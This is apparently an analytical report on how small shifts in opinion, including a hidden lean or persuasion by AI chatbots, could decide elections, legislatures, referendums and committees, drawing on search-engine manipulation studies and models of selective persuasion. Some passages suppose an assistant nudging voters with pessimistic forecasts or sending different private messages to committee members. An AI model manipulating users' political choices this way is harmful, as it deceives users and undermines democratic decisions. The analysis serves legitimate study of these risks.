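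Finstad had won this district by nearly 17 points in 2024, and MPR News reports that before the vote, few people thought the seat was likely to change hands. If a forecast had put Finstad ahead by 53 to 47, with 3 points of shared uncertainty, a 0.08-point shift would have changed his chance of winning by about 0.6 percentage points, compared with about 1 point in an evenly balanced race. A campaign that could produce such a shift in 100 even races would expect to change the result of about one of them, without knowing in advance which one.

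The contest for control of the House was much less close. Johnson's win gave Democrats 260 of the 435 seats, with two Louisiana seats still to be decided in run-offs on 12 December. Democrats would have had to lose 43 seats to fall short of a majority. If House races were spread around the 50 percent line as Mulligan and Hunter's state races were, a nationwide shift of 0.08 points towards the Republicans would have flipped less than one seat on average. A shift of 1.7 points would have flipped about 15, and flipping 43 would have taken a shift of about 5 points. The real numbers depend on how many Democrats won narrowly this year.

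Sometimes, though, control of a chamber does depend on one seat. The Center for American Progress' *The Power of One Vote* describes how party control of Virginia's House of Delegates came down to one tied race in 2017. It also describes the effect of Al Franken's 312-vote win in Minnesota's 2008 US Senate election. His margin was almost the same as Johnson's but had much larger consequences. Franken's seat gave Democrats the 60 Senate votes they needed to overcome Republican opposition to the Affordable Care Act, which extended health insurance to millions of people.

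The closest results of 2026 came from smaller electorates. Political Wire's *Recounts Find Four Who Won by a Single Vote* (2026) quotes a Boston Globe report that four incoming members of the New Hampshire House of Representatives won by one vote. In the Franklin district, a recount turned Democrat Vivian Marie Hall's three-vote loss into a one-vote win (Wisniewski, 2026, *After a recount, NH House seat decided by a single vote*). Before the recounts, the NH House GOP's list, *NH Election Results*, showed at least six seats with margins of two or three votes.

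In a district with 3,000 voters, a shift of 0.08 points is two or three people. That could reverse a one-vote result, but so could a few misread or misplaced ballots. *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats* (Skinner, 2026) describes an Ohio state legislative race whose result changed when officials found uncounted ballots. In Texas, the Democrat Brittany Black asked for a recount after losing a state House race by seven votes, and workers had to review tens of thousands of ballots. In an Indiana state senate race, the Republican led by 297 votes, or 0.6 percentage points. Counting errors would rarely reverse a lead of that size, but a shift of just over 0.3 points would.

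### The 2015 argument about search engines

Epstein and Robertson argued in 2015 that a search engine could decide close elections by ranking pages higher if they favour one candidate. They called this the search engine manipulation effect. Epstein (2023) reprints the paper in his testimony to a US Senate committee.

Participants said whom they would vote for, read about the candidates using an imitation search engine, and then answered again. Everyone had access to the same web pages, but the order differed between groups. Epstein and Robertson measured the increase in support for the candidate favoured by the order, as a percentage of that candidate's support before the search. In an online experiment, 2,100 Americans considered two Australian politicians whom most barely knew, and the favoured candidate's support rose by 37 percent. Among 2,150 undecided voters in India during the 2014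 national election, it rose by 10.6 percent.

Epstein and Robertson estimated the largest margin that a biased ranking could overturn by multiplying together the share of voters who are online, the share of those who are undecided, and the percentage rise in the favoured candidate's support. In their example, 80 percent of voters are online, 10 percent of those are undecided, and support rises by 25 percent, which gives a margin of 2 points.

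The calculation works if the undecided voters begin evenly split. They make up 8 percent of the electorate, so 4 percent initially prefer the favoured candidate. A 25 percent rise in that share moves 1 percent of the electorate from the rival to the favoured candidate, which changes the margin by 2 points. With the 10.6 percent rise from India, the change would be about 0.85 points, or somewhat less in a race with three candidates.

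Epstein and Robertson concluded that biased search rankings could affect a substantial number of elections, since nearly a quarter of national elections have margins below 3 percent. They cited an estimate that the conservative television channel Fox News had moved 0.4 to 0.7 percent of votes to conservative candidates. That is about as large as the 0.5-point case for chatbots, so a shift of this size has a precedent in ordinary media. They measured the effect of a biased search immediately afterwards, and acknowledged that it might fade within hours.

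In *Watching the watchers*, the computer scientist Katharina Zweig objects that their measure makes the effect look much larger than it is. It adds together the people who moved towards each candidate in separate groups, although a real search engine would favour only one candidate. In India, 77 of the 2,150 participants moved, and Zweig estimates the realistic effect at 2 to 4 percent of voters, depending on the candidate. With three candidates, the measure can exceed 100 percent.

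The formula for the winning margin is right when two candidates start with equal support, as the example above shows, so Zweig goes too far in rejecting it too. Epstein and Robertson's mistake was to describe the percentage rise as the share of undecided voters who could be swayed. With two candidates, the true share is half as large.

The most widely repeated figures have weaker support. Epstein and Robertson said biased rankings could shift 20 percent or more of undecided voters, but in India they reached that figure only by leaving out the participants who had turned against the favoured candidate. A shift of 80 percent came from one group, moderate Republicans. Zweig points out that researchers who check many small groups will find some extreme results by chance.

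In *The power of Big Data to control the outcome of elections*, Epstein (2016) went further and claimed that Google had already been deciding more than 25 percent of the world's national elections. The experiments cannot support that claim, because the researchers created the biased rankings themselves and the results do not show that Google's rankings favoured anyone. A biased ranking can also reverse a close election only if it favours the candidate who would otherwise have lost.

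Google dismissed the research as the work of a misguided amateur, according to Government Technology. In the Los Angeles Times' *This psychologist claims Google search results unfairly steer voters to the left* (2019), Ramesh Srinivasan, who studies technology and politics at UCLA, doubted that search engines were harming Republicans but called the wider question extremely important.

Epstein and co-authors have since repeated and extended the experiments. Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2018), in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, measured a shift of 39 percent in a study of 3,600 people from 39 countries, and tested changes to search pages that might reduce it. Epstein and Li (2024), in *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, tested subjects other than candidates, such as fracking and whether AI is useful or dangerous. Among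 1,137 participants without strong opinions on these subjects, support for the view favoured by the search results rose by 18 to 31 percent.

These percentages overstate the shift for the reason Zweig gives. In the AI experiment, the 25 percent rise was an increase from 124 to 155 people in a combined group of 246, so about 13 percent of the group changed sides.

In *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, Epstein, Lee and colleagues (2022) studied something closer to a chatbot than earlier research had. In experiments with 1,736 Americans, they tested the influence of a single answer, either shown in a box above the search results or spoken by a voice assistant. People who get one answer have less opportunity to compare sources than people who read a list of links.

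If the effects of repeated exposure add up, a small bias could eventually reverse a much wider margin. Epstein and Robertson expected opinions to move further as people saw biased rankings hundreds of times. *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)* cites a later study, *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)*, in which the effects of repeated exposures on imitations of Google, X and Alexa did add up.

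Velez and colleagues found no such build-up in their eight-week experiment. Their result is probably the better guide to everyday chatbot use, but the experiment covered occasional remarks about one policy. People who repeatedly search for information about an election may respond differently.

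## Which electoral rules magnify a small swing?

Bush won Florida in 2000 and Johnson won his Minnesota seat in 2026 by a few hundred votes each. Florida's result decided who became president, while Johnson's only added a seat to a large majority. The effect of a narrow margin depends on the electoral rule, because each rule puts its thresholds in a different place.

### Single-member districts

In the United States, Britain and India, each district elects one member of the national lower house, usually the candidate with the most votes. Political scientists study such systems with a seats–votes curve (Andrew Gelman, Jonathan Katz and Gary King, in Crigler, Just and McCaffery's *Rethinking the Vote*, 2004), which gives the fraction of seats a party wins at each level of its average district vote. To draw one, analysts often assume a uniform swing, which adds the same number of points to the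 party's vote share in every district.

Suppose two parties compete for 100 seats, and one party's district vote shares follow a bell curve around 50 percent. If the standard deviation is 13 points, about three districts lie between 49 and 50 percent, so a uniform swing of 1 point gives the party about three more seats. The same swing gives it about eight more seats if the standard deviation is 5 points, and about two if it is 20. The slope of the seats–votes curve is the density of districts at the 50 percent line, just as the leverage of a common shift in a single race is the density of the forecast there.

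The cube law, an old rule of thumb, also implies a slope of about three. Under this rule, the ratio of the two parties' seats is the cube of the ratio of their votes, so 51 percent of the votes brings 53 percent of the seats, and 55 percent brings 65 percent. The state legislative races that Mulligan and Hunter studied imply a slope of about two. With a slope of two to three, a 1-point swing moves 9 to 13 of the 435 seats in the US House of Representatives, or 13 to 20 of the 650 in Britain's House of Commons.

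Swings vary from district to district, but the variation mostly cancels out if it is unrelated to how close each district is. A party can therefore expect a small shift to bring it a few seats at almost any level of national support. In this respect a legislature is less sensitive than a single national vote.

Control of the legislature again depends on an all-or-nothing threshold, a majority of seats. In 2024 Republicans won 220 House seats and Democrats 215. The three closest Republican wins were in Iowa, Colorado and Pennsylvania, with margins of 0.2, 0.7 and 1.0 points. A uniform swing of just over 0.5 points would have given Democrats all three seats and control of the House. About 3,700 of the nearly 150 million people who voted for the House nationwide could have done the same by switching sides in those districts. In 2026 flipping the House would have taken a swing of about 5 points.

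With more than two serious candidates, a candidate can win with far less than 50 percent of the vote. In Britain's 2024 election, the Labour candidate in South West Norfolk defeated the former prime minister Liz Truss with 26.7 percent. The margin was 630 votes, so 316 Labour voters could have reversed the result by switching to Truss.

District maps also affect how many seats change hands in a small swing. Gelman, Katz and King describe how a party that controls the map can pack its opponents into a few very safe districts and spread its own supporters over as many winnable ones as possible. This wins the party more seats for the same votes, but if it spreads its supporters too thinly, it holds many seats with just over 50 percent and can lose them all in a modest swing. A map that makes seats safe for both parties reduces the effect of a swing, because few districts are near 50 percent.

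### The Electoral College

A US presidential candidate needs 270 of the 538 electoral votes. All states except Maine and Nebraska give all their electoral votes to the candidate with the most votes in the state. One person's vote therefore decides the presidency only if the state is tied and its electoral votes are needed for a majority.

Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009), in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, estimated the chance that one vote would decide the 2008 presidential election, using state forecasts based on the latest polls a week beforehand. They multiplied the probability that a state's electoral votes would be necessary to win by the probability that the state would be tied if they were. Suppose a state with 4 million voters has a 3 percent chance of being necessary and, if it is, the probability density of its vote share at 50 percent is 13. Each voter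 then has a 13 in 4 million chance of breaking a tie in the state, or about 1 in 300,000. Multiplying that by 3 percent gives about a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the election.

A single vote was most likely to matter in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado, where it had an estimated 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the election. The estimated average for all American voters was 1 in 60 million.

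The leverage of a shift is the sum of these chances across all voters. About 131 million people voted in 2008, and at an average of 1 in 60 million their chances add up to about 2.2. A 1-point shift across the whole country would have changed a candidate's chance of winning by about 2.2 percentage points. This is much less than the 13 points in an even race with 3 points of uncertainty, mainly because Barack Obama was the clear favourite. The four most influential states cast about 6 percent of the votes but accounted for about a third of the leverage. A campaign that could choose where to use a persuasive chatbot would have gained six times as much per voter in those states as in the country as a whole.

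This concentration does not seem to make the whole system more sensitive. Gelman and Katz (2001), in *How much does a vote count?*, compared the Electoral College with a national popular vote and with a system that gives one electoral vote to the winner of each congressional district. They added random swings to the actual results of every presidential election from 1960 to 2000, then calculated the average chance that one vote would decide the election under each rule. The average varied widely from one election to the next, but it was about the same under all three rules.

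A nationwide shift would therefore have had about the same effect on a candidate's chances under any of these rules. Winner-take-all mainly determines in which states a shift in votes has the most effect. Replacing the Electoral College would barely reduce the expected influence of a popular assistant that leans the same way for users everywhere, but the rule matters a great deal for a campaign that targets particular states.

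Gelman and Katz assume that people would have voted the same way under each system. They acknowledge that this is doubtful, since turnout in California and Texas might have been higher in 2000 if every vote in the country had counted equally. Campaigns would also have spent their money elsewhere.

The theory of voting blocs had suggested a larger difference. Gelman and Katz illustrate it with nine people who vote by tossing coins. The members of a bloc first vote among themselves, and the majority side gets all the bloc's votes.

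| Arrangement of the nine voters | Chance that a bloc member decides | Chance that another voter decides | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No blocs | – | 27.3% | 27.3% |
| Three blocs of three | 25.0% | – | 25.0% |
| One bloc of three | 39.1% | 15.6% | 23.4% |
| One bloc of five | 37.5% | 0% | 20.8% |

Joining a bloc increases a member's influence but reduces everyone else's by more in total. Gelman and Katz compare this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's best choice leaves everyone worse off. Blocs lower average influence when voters flip coins because an even split is then the most likely result. In real elections, one candidate may be well ahead nationally while some states are close, and blocs can then raise the average.

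Coin-flip models also misled earlier researchers about which states benefit. Banzhaf argued in 1968 that the Electoral College gave voters in large states too much power. If votes were coin flips, large states would be nearly tied often enough that their extra electoral votes would more than offset each voter's smaller share of the state's vote. But real margins shrink only slightly as electorates grow, and Gelman and Katz conclude that voters in the smallest states have a small advantage, because each state gets two electoral votes in addition to those based on its population.

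The Electoral College can also move the share of the national vote needed to win the presidency away from half. Gelman, Katz and King simulated elections at different levels of national support to find the share a Democrat would need. They found that an even national vote usually gave the candidates about even odds, and that a Democrat with more than 51 percent of the two-party vote would almost surely win. They concluded that the popular and electoral votes would disagree only when the national vote was very close, perhaps within half a percentage point.

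In the 2016 US presidential election, Hillary Clinton received 51.1 percent of the votes cast for the two main candidates, 2.9 million more than Donald Trump, and lost. She would have won if about 39,000 Trump voters in Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin had switched to her. A uniform national swing of 0.4 points would also have been enough, so she needed about 51.5 percent of the two-party vote. Under a popular vote, Trump would have needed a shift of about 1 point in his favour to win. The share a candidate needs under the existing system depends on how each party's voters are distributed among the states, which changes over time.

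### Two-round systems

Many countries elect their president in two rounds. If no candidate gets more than half the votes, the top two go on to a run-off. The system has a threshold at 50 percent in each round, and another between second and third place in the first round.

In a two-round election, whether the leading candidate passes 50 percent in the first round often changes little. In Turkey's 2023 election, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan received 49.5 percent in the first round, half a point short of avoiding a run-off, which he won two weeks later with 52 percent. The contest for second place can matter much more, because it determines who faces the leader in the run-off.

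In the first round of France's 2002 presidential election, the conservative president, Jacques Chirac, received 19.9 percent of the vote. The far-right candidate Jean-Marie Le Pen came second with 16.9 percent, and the Socialist prime minister, Lionel Jospin, was eliminated with 16.2 percent. The gap between Le Pen and Jospin was about 195,000 votes out of 28.5 million. If 0.34 percent of voters had switched from Le Pen to Jospin, Jospin would have reached the run-off.

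Few of Le Pen's voters were likely to do that, but Jospin also lost votes to several other left-wing candidates. One of them, Christiane Taubira, received 660,000 votes. If 30 percent of her voters had chosen Jospin, he would have overtaken Le Pen. Persuading someone to switch between two candidates they like is probably easier than persuading them to cross from left to right, so the contest for second place may be especially open to small influences. Claude gave the Los Angeles voter this kind of advice about the mayoral race.

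Chirac won the run-off against Le Pen with 82 percent of the vote, whereas polls before the first round had suggested that a run-off against Jospin would be close. If Jospin would have had about an even chance, Le Pen's finishing ahead of him raised Chirac's chance of re-election from about one half to near certainty. In general, the effect of a shift on the final result is the change in a candidate's probability of reaching the run-off, multiplied by the difference that the candidate's presence there makes to who wins. When the favourite would easily beat either opponent, even a shift that decides second place has almost no effect on who becomes president.

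Romania's 2024 presidential election had a much narrower gap. The nationalist Călin Georgescu led the first round, and Elena Lasconi beat the prime minister, Marcel Ciolacu, for second place by 2,740 votes out of about 9.2 million. If 1,371 Lasconi voters, or 0.015 percent of all voters, had switched to Ciolacu, he would have faced Georgescu in the run-off instead. The Constitutional Court annulled the election before the run-off.

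### The last seat in a proportional system

Proportional systems respond to most shifts almost as smoothly as the divided budget, but parliaments cannot give a party a fraction of a seat. Germany's Federal Returning Officer, who is responsible for national elections, divides every party's votes by the same number and rounds the results to whole seats. The officer adjusts that divisor until the total matches the number of seats in the parliament, the Bundestag. If a party's result ends in exactly half a seat, the officer draws lots.

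In Germany's 2025 election, each of the 630 seats represented about 68,000 votes. The Christian Democratic Union (CDU) was closest to gaining another seat, needing about 12,400 more votes, or 0.025 percentage points. But that seat would have come from its Bavarian sister party, the Christian Social Union (CSU). The two parties form one group in parliament, so the group would still have had 208 members.

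Rounding votes to whole seats creates many small thresholds, and crossing one moves a single seat. That seat can decide who governs if the two blocs are otherwise equal, but a small shift usually has only a small effect.

### How 9,529 votes kept a party out of the Bundestag

A legal threshold makes the same system far more sensitive to small swings near the cutoff. In Germany, a party normally gets no seats if it wins less than 5 percent of the second votes, which voters cast for a party instead of a local candidate. According to the Federal Returning Officer's *Press release no. 27/25 of 24. Februar 2025* (2025), a party can also qualify by winning three constituencies. Parties of national minorities are exempt. In 2021, Die Linke received only 4.9 percent but entered the Bundestag with 39 members because it won three constituencies.

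The Sahra Wagenknecht Alliance (BSW), founded in 2024 after a split from Die Linke, had no such protection in the election of 23 February 2025. The Bundestag election review committee's *Zweite Beschlussempfehlung des Wahlprüfungsausschusses* (2025) gives the party's final count as 2,472,947 votes, or 4.981 percent. It was 9,529 votes short of the 5 percent threshold. No party had ever missed entering the Bundestag so narrowly, according to the Walsroder Zeitung's *Keine Neuauszählung der Bundestagswahl* (2026).

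If 9,529 people who voted for other parties had chosen the BSW, it would have reached the 5 percent threshold. That is 0.019 percent of voters, or about 1 in 5,200. If the extra votes had come from people who stayed home, the party would have needed about 10,030, because each additional ballot also raises the total used to calculate the threshold. The German broadcaster DW reported a provisional shortfall of 13,435 votes. Officials then found 4,277 more BSW votes, but they also found 7,425 more valid votes in all, which raised the threshold by about 370, so the shortfall fell by only 3,906.

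The government's majority depended on those votes. The CDU/CSU won 208 seats and the Social Democrats (SPD) 120, according to the Federal Returning Officer's *2025 Bundestag election* (2025). Their coalition under Friedrich Merz had 328 seats, 12 more than the 316 it needed. An opinion article, The European Conservative's *The 9,500-Vote Question* (2025), estimates that the BSW would have received 34 seats if it had entered parliament, 18 of them from the coalition. The official vote totals give the same result if the extra BSW votes came from parties outside parliament. The coalition would have had 310 seats, six short of a majority, and would probably have needed a third partner. The BSW expected 35 seats. At exactly 5 percent, its votes would have been worth about 34.5 seats, so a few hundred more could have decided whether it received 34 or 35.

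The BSW would have needed about 280 additional votes for each of those 34 seats, whereas a seat usually takes 68,000. For parties already well above 5 percent, a shift of 0.019 points would have moved less than one seat on average. The free-market FDP, with 4.3 percent, also fell below the 5 percent threshold, but it needed about 334,000 more votes to reach it.

The coalition's majority was fragile even without the BSW in the Bundestag. Merz received 310 votes in the first ballot for chancellor, according to the Belgian broadcaster BRF, although the coalition had 328 members. By coincidence, the coalition would have held 310 seats if the BSW had entered. Merz won a second ballot the same day.

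The estimated effect of hidden persuasion, 0.08 points, would equal about 40,000 votes in Germany, four times the BSW's shortfall. But the estimate is based on American data and may not apply to a choice between eight or more German parties. A lean that favored several parties would also have helped each of them less.

A small shift in opinion is more likely to change the result for a small party near a threshold than for a candidate in a two-way race, because forecasts of a small party's vote usually have a smaller error in percentage points. If the threshold is 5 percent and a party's expected share is also 5 percent, give or take 1 point, a shift of 0.08 points raises its chance of entering parliament from 50 to about 53 percent. In an even two-candidate race with 3 points of uncertainty, the same shift raises a candidate's chance of winning by only about 1 percentage point. Supporters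 may also leave a party if they believe it will miss the threshold and their votes will be wasted. An assistant could therefore affect the result by giving users a pessimistic forecast, without making any argument about the party's policies.

The BSW asked for a recount, arguing that officials had credited some of its votes to Bündnis Deutschland, a small party with a similar name that stood next to it on most ballot papers. One misplaced ballot in each of a tenth of the 95,109 polling districts would have accounted for the shortfall. The party projected that about 33,000 votes may have been miscounted, according to the Bayerische Staatszeitung.

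German law gives the Bundestag the first decision on such complaints, so members whose majority was at stake had to judge the case. On 4 December 2025 the review committee recommended rejecting the recount, with only the far-right AfD voting against. The full Bundestag rejected the recount two weeks later. The BSW then went to the Federal Constitutional Court, whose judges unanimously dismissed the complaint (Rath 2026, *BSW-Wahlbeschwerde abgelehnt*). The court made its decision on 20 October 2026 and published it in November. It ruled the complaint inadmissible because the party had described possible errors but no sufficiently concrete error that would have changed the distribution of seats. The BSW remains without seats.

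### Referendums and turnout quotas

Most referendums need only a majority of the votes to pass, but some also require a minimum turnout. In Italy, a referendum to repeal a law is valid only if more than half of the eligible voters take part. In April 1999, 91.5 percent of those who took part voted to abolish the proportional share of seats in the lower house, but the proposal failed because turnout was 49.6 percent. About 200,000 more participants, or 0.4 percent of the electorate, would have made the vote valid.

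When a referendum requires a minimum turnout, extra votes against a proposal can cause it to pass. Suppose a town with 1,000 eligible voters requires 50 percent turnout, and 300 people vote yes and 190 vote no. Turnout is 49 percent, so the proposal fails. If another 20 opponents vote, turnout rises to 51 percent and the proposal passes by 300 to 210. Opponents therefore do better to stay at home when they expect turnout to be near the minimum. A chatbot that reminded everybody to vote, without favouring either side, could decide such a referendum. In an ordinary election, a neutral reminder changes the result only if it brings out more of one side's supporters than the other's.

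A different quota requires the yes votes to reach a minimum share of the whole electorate, so not voting has the same effect on it as voting no. In Scotland's 1979 referendum on creating a regional assembly, 51.6 percent of voters were in favour, but they made up only 32.9 percent of the electorate, and the law required 40 percent. A small shift in opinion would not have changed the outcome, because the yes side was about 7 points short of the quota. Under a simple majority, the result would have been reversed if just over 1.6 percent of voters had switched from yes to no.

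Raising the required majority helps prevent narrow decisions only if support is not close to the new threshold. When Montenegro voted on independence from Serbia in 2006, the European Union had insisted on a threshold of 55 percent, and 55.5 percent voted yes. If about 2,100 of the 416,000 voters had switched to no, independence would have failed with just under 55 percent support.

Voters can also correct an election result more easily than a referendum result. A party that loses a seat because of a brief influence on voters can compete again in a few years, although Lee's study found that narrowly winning a seat makes a party more likely to win it next time. Independence, or leaving an international organisation, is much harder to undo. The United Kingdom left the European Union in 2020, and a government that wanted to rejoin would have to negotiate new terms with all the EU's members.

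Not every referendum is final. Irish voters rejected the EU's Lisbon Treaty in 2008, with 53 percent against, and approved it in 2009, with 67 percent in favour, after the government obtained assurances on issues such as taxation and neutrality. Colombia's government renegotiated the peace agreement that voters had narrowly rejected in 2016, and Congress approved the new version within two months. Because governments can try again after voters choose the status quo, a shift that tips a vote towards a lasting change usually matters more than one that tips it towards the status quo.

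### The shift needed in real cases

The table gives the smallest share of voters who would have had to switch to change each result. For Italy it gives the share of eligible voters who would have had to take part. All but one of these votes were decided by less than one percentage point, so a typical contest would need a far larger shift.

| Rule | Where the threshold lies | Case | Shift needed |
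|---|---|---|---|
| Single-member district | Between the top two candidates | Minnesota's 1st district, 2026 | 0.05 points |
| Majority in a chamber of single-member districts | In the seat that completes the majority | US House, 2024 | 0.5 points in every district |
| Electoral College | In the states that complete 270 electoral votes | US president, 2016 | 0.4 points in three states |
| Two rounds | Between second and third place | France, 2002 | 0.34 points |
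| Two rounds | Between second and third place | Romania, 2024 | 0.015 points |
| Proportional, last seat | At the rounding point for each party | CDU, Germany, 2025 | 0.025 points, for one seat |
| Proportional, legal threshold | At 5% of the vote | BSW, Germany, 2025 | 0.019 points, for about 34 seats |
| Referendum, simple majority | At 50% of the vote | United Kingdom, 2016 | 1.9 points |
| Referendum, supermajority | At 55% of the vote | Montenegro, 2006 | 0.5 points |
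| Referendum, turnout quota | At 50% of eligible voters | Italy, 1999 | 0.4 points more turnout |

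## When can AI advice tip a committee, a court or a legislature?

An influence that changes one mind in a thousand can decide a close national election, but on a committee of nine the smallest possible change is one vote in nine. Anyone who wants to influence the committee has only nine people to reach and usually knows their names.

### Nine members

A small shift in every voter's opinion changes the odds much less in a nine-member committee than in an even national election. If the nine members vote by tossing fair coins, as in the earlier example, each has a 27 percent chance of deciding the result. An influence that raises every member's probability of approving a proposal from 50 to 51 percent therefore raises the proposal's chance of passing from 50 to about 52.5 percent. In an even national election with 3 points of shared uncertainty, the same shift raises one side's chance of winning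 from 50 to about 63 percent.

The committee is vulnerable because each member has a large share of the vote. The table shows what happens when a persuader wins some members over completely and the rest are still equally likely to vote either way.

| Members won over | Chance that the proposal passes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 64% |
| 2 | 77% |
| 3 | 89% |
| 4 | 97% |
| 5 | 100% |

Winning over one member raises the chance of winning the vote by about 14 percentage points. To gain as much in the evenly matched election, a campaign would have to switch the votes of about 100,000 people in an electorate of 10 million.

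Real committee members don't vote at random, and their colleagues often know where they stand. In August 2025, four of the nine members of the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee, which sets British interest rates, wanted to cut the rate by a quarter of a point. Four wanted to leave it unchanged, and the ninth wanted a half-point cut. The committee voted again, the ninth member settled for a quarter point, and the cut passed 5–4. When a vote is that close, an argument that changes one member's mind can change a country's interest rate. If the split had been 7–2, changing the minds of two members of the majority would not have changed the result.

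### One assistant for all nine

By Condorcet's reasoning, a committee can be more reliable than its members because their independent errors tend to cancel. Suppose each member working alone judges a proposal correctly 70 percent of the time, and so does an AI assistant. The table compares three committees.

| How members form their views | Each member is right | The majority is right | All nine are wrong |
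|---|---|---|---|
| Each works alone | 70% | 90% | 1 time in 51,000 |
| Each follows the assistant half the time | 70% | 75% | 1 time in 160 |
| Everyone always follows the assistant | 70% | 70% | 3 times in 10 |

When the members of a nine-person committee each follow the same AI assistant just half the time, the committee loses most of the benefit of having nine people, even though no member becomes a worse judge.

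A more accurate assistant doesn't necessarily solve this. If it were right 80 percent of the time and everyone followed it, each member's accuracy would rise by 10 points, but the committee's would fall from 90 to 80 percent. The committee's decisions would improve only if the assistant were more accurate than the independent majority, as it would be at 95 percent.

Requiring a larger majority does not protect against an error that everyone shares. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) proves that as members' errors become perfectly correlated, a committee behaves like a single member under any voting threshold. If nine members each wrongly approve a bad proposal 30 percent of the time, and their errors are independent, they will almost never approve it unanimously. If they all follow one assistant with that error rate, they will approve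 it unanimously 30 percent of the time.

Between these extremes, *Odds Law* (2026) calculates that n members with a correlation of γ between any two votes are worth n/(1 + (n − 1)γ) independent voters. Nine members are worth five independent ones if the correlation is 0.1, and fewer than two if it is 0.5. At 0.1, even a thousand members are worth only about ten. The formula describes how much the vote share varies, so it doesn't by itself give the committee's chance of being right.

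Answers from copies of one model are highly correlated. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten AI agents running the same model bet on forecasting questions and had the predictive value of about 1.4 independent forecasters. Together they were right 67.6 percent of the time, no better than a single agent (70.2 percent).

Members might avoid the problem by using different companies' assistants. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. These correlations probably overstate how much the models share flaws. The study defines a model's error as its forecast minus what happened, so two models that each give an event a 70 percent chance make the same error if it doesn't happen, even if 70 percent was the best possible forecast.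 Some of the correlation therefore comes from outcomes that nobody could have predicted.

Asking many assistants can also make people too confident. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates 14 advisers that are each right 70 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, all 14 are wrong on about one in 20 million questions. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, all 14 are wrong on about 1.5 percent of questions. At least two advisers take each side on 95 percent of questions when errors are independent, but on only 63 percent at a correlation of 0.5. A committee member may therefore mistake agreement among correlated assistants for independent confirmation.

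All these figures describe AI systems alone. Members also have their own knowledge and argue with one another, so the correlation between their votes depends on how closely they follow the advice. The sycophancy experiment described earlier suggests that users converge somewhat even when the chatbot favours each user's initial leaning.

### How to persuade a group

A persuader doesn't have to convince every member separately. *Consensus building* (Caillaud and Tirole 2007) models a sponsor who has a detailed report on a project and chooses which committee members may read it. A member gains G if the project suits them and loses L if it doesn't, and reading the report takes time and effort worth c to them. Members who are nearly sure the project will harm them refuse to read the report, and those who are nearly sure it will benefit them approve the project without reading. The rest would read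 the report if the sponsor let them.

Suppose G and L are both 1 and c is 0.2. A member then approves without reading if the project has at least a 50 percent chance of suiting them. Ben puts that chance at 30 percent. If he decides alone, the sponsor has to show him the report, and the project passes 30 percent of the time.

Now suppose Anna must also agree. She thinks the project has a 45 percent chance of suiting her, and it suits both of them in 25 percent of cases. The sponsor shows the report only to Anna. If she approves, Ben can infer that the project suits her, and so has a 56 percent chance (25 divided by 45) of suiting him. He therefore approves without reading the report. The project now passes 45 percent of the time, so adding a second sceptic with a veto has helped the sponsor.

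Caillaud and Tirole call a member like Anna an informational pivot, and they call the sequence in which one member's approval wins over the next a persuasion cascade. An AI assistant could strengthen the cascade if the members trust its verdict as they would that of a colleague who has read the report. Anyone who can influence the verdict then gains the members' votes too. But the assistant could break the cascade if it gives Ben an easy way to examine the project himself, because the sponsor can't stop him from checking. The project then passes only when it suits both members, which is 25 percent of the time.

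Selective evidence can also win a vote without any false statements. In *Persuading Voters*, Alonso and Câmara (2016) give an example in which three voters, A, B and C, decide by simple majority on a policy that will make one of them gain 1.1 and the other two lose 1 each. Each voter is equally likely to be the one who gains, so each expects to lose 0.3 and nobody supports the policy.

A politician then commissions a study that will identify one voter who is certain to lose. If it names C, then A and B each have an even chance of gaining 1.1 or losing 1, so each expects to gain 0.05 and votes yes. Whichever voter the study names, the other two pass the policy. Every announcement is true, but each voter still loses 0.3 on average.

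A unanimity rule defeats this strategy because the three voters' gains and losses always add up to −0.9, so no information can leave all three expecting a gain. Alonso and Câmara prove that under simple majority, the politician's influence always leaves a majority of voters no better off. If voters agree on which circumstances make the proposal better or worse, a majority prefers any supermajority rule to simple majority. Under a supermajority rule, the politician has to provide more informative evidence to win, but the group may also reject some good proposals. A higher threshold can protect a group from selective evidence, but not from an error that all its members share.

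In that example everyone hears the same announcement, but private messages give a persuader more options. Chan, Li and Wang (2015), in *Discriminatory Persuasion*, point out that a public message strong enough to win the last vote needed makes members who are easier to persuade more certain than necessary. With private messages, the persuader can use that extra certainty to win over members who are harder to persuade. Different majorities then form on different occasions, and no member knows which one they belong to.

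A nine-member committee is enough to show the effect. Suppose a project has a 30 percent chance of being good, and each member supports it if they think it is at least 50 percent likely to be good. The persuader knows whether the project is good and always recommends a good one to every member. The members know the persuader's rule for recommending bad projects, but not whether this project is good.

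| What the persuader does with a bad project | Chance that the project passes |
|---|---|
| Never recommends it | 30% |
| Recommends it to all nine members, 3 times in 7 | 60% |
| Recommends it to six random members, 9 times in 14 | 75% |
| Recommends it to five random members, 27 times in 35 | 84% |

Under the last three plans, a member who receives a recommendation correctly concludes that the project is 50 percent likely to be good. But with five recipients, a careful member can work out that it is better to vote no. The member's vote matters only if exactly four others vote yes, and that happens only when the project is bad.

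*Persuading Strategic Voters* (Kerman, Herings and Karos) shows how a persuader can avoid this. If the rule doesn't require unanimity, the best plan that gives members no reason to second-guess the message is one in which no single vote ever decides the outcome. The plan with six recipients works this way because it produces one more vote than the project needs.

Chan, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal Persuasion*, study votes that can hurt the member who casts them, as when a yes vote would anger the member's allies. Private messages again raise the persuader's chance of success, but success can be certain only if at least one member, deciding alone, would have voted yes without any persuasion. Heese and Lauermann (2019), in *Persuasion and Information Aggregation in Elections*, find that in large elections a persuader who adds information can achieve any outcome in some equilibrium,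 even when the voters would otherwise have chosen correctly. That equilibrium is only one way the voters could behave, so the result doesn't predict that persuasion will succeed.

An assistant that talks privately with each member is well suited to sending different messages to different people. These models of persuasion describe the most a persuader could achieve, because they assume that the persuader plans every message and that members calculate exactly. If nine colleagues compared the answers they received, they would quickly discover that only some of them had been told to support the project.

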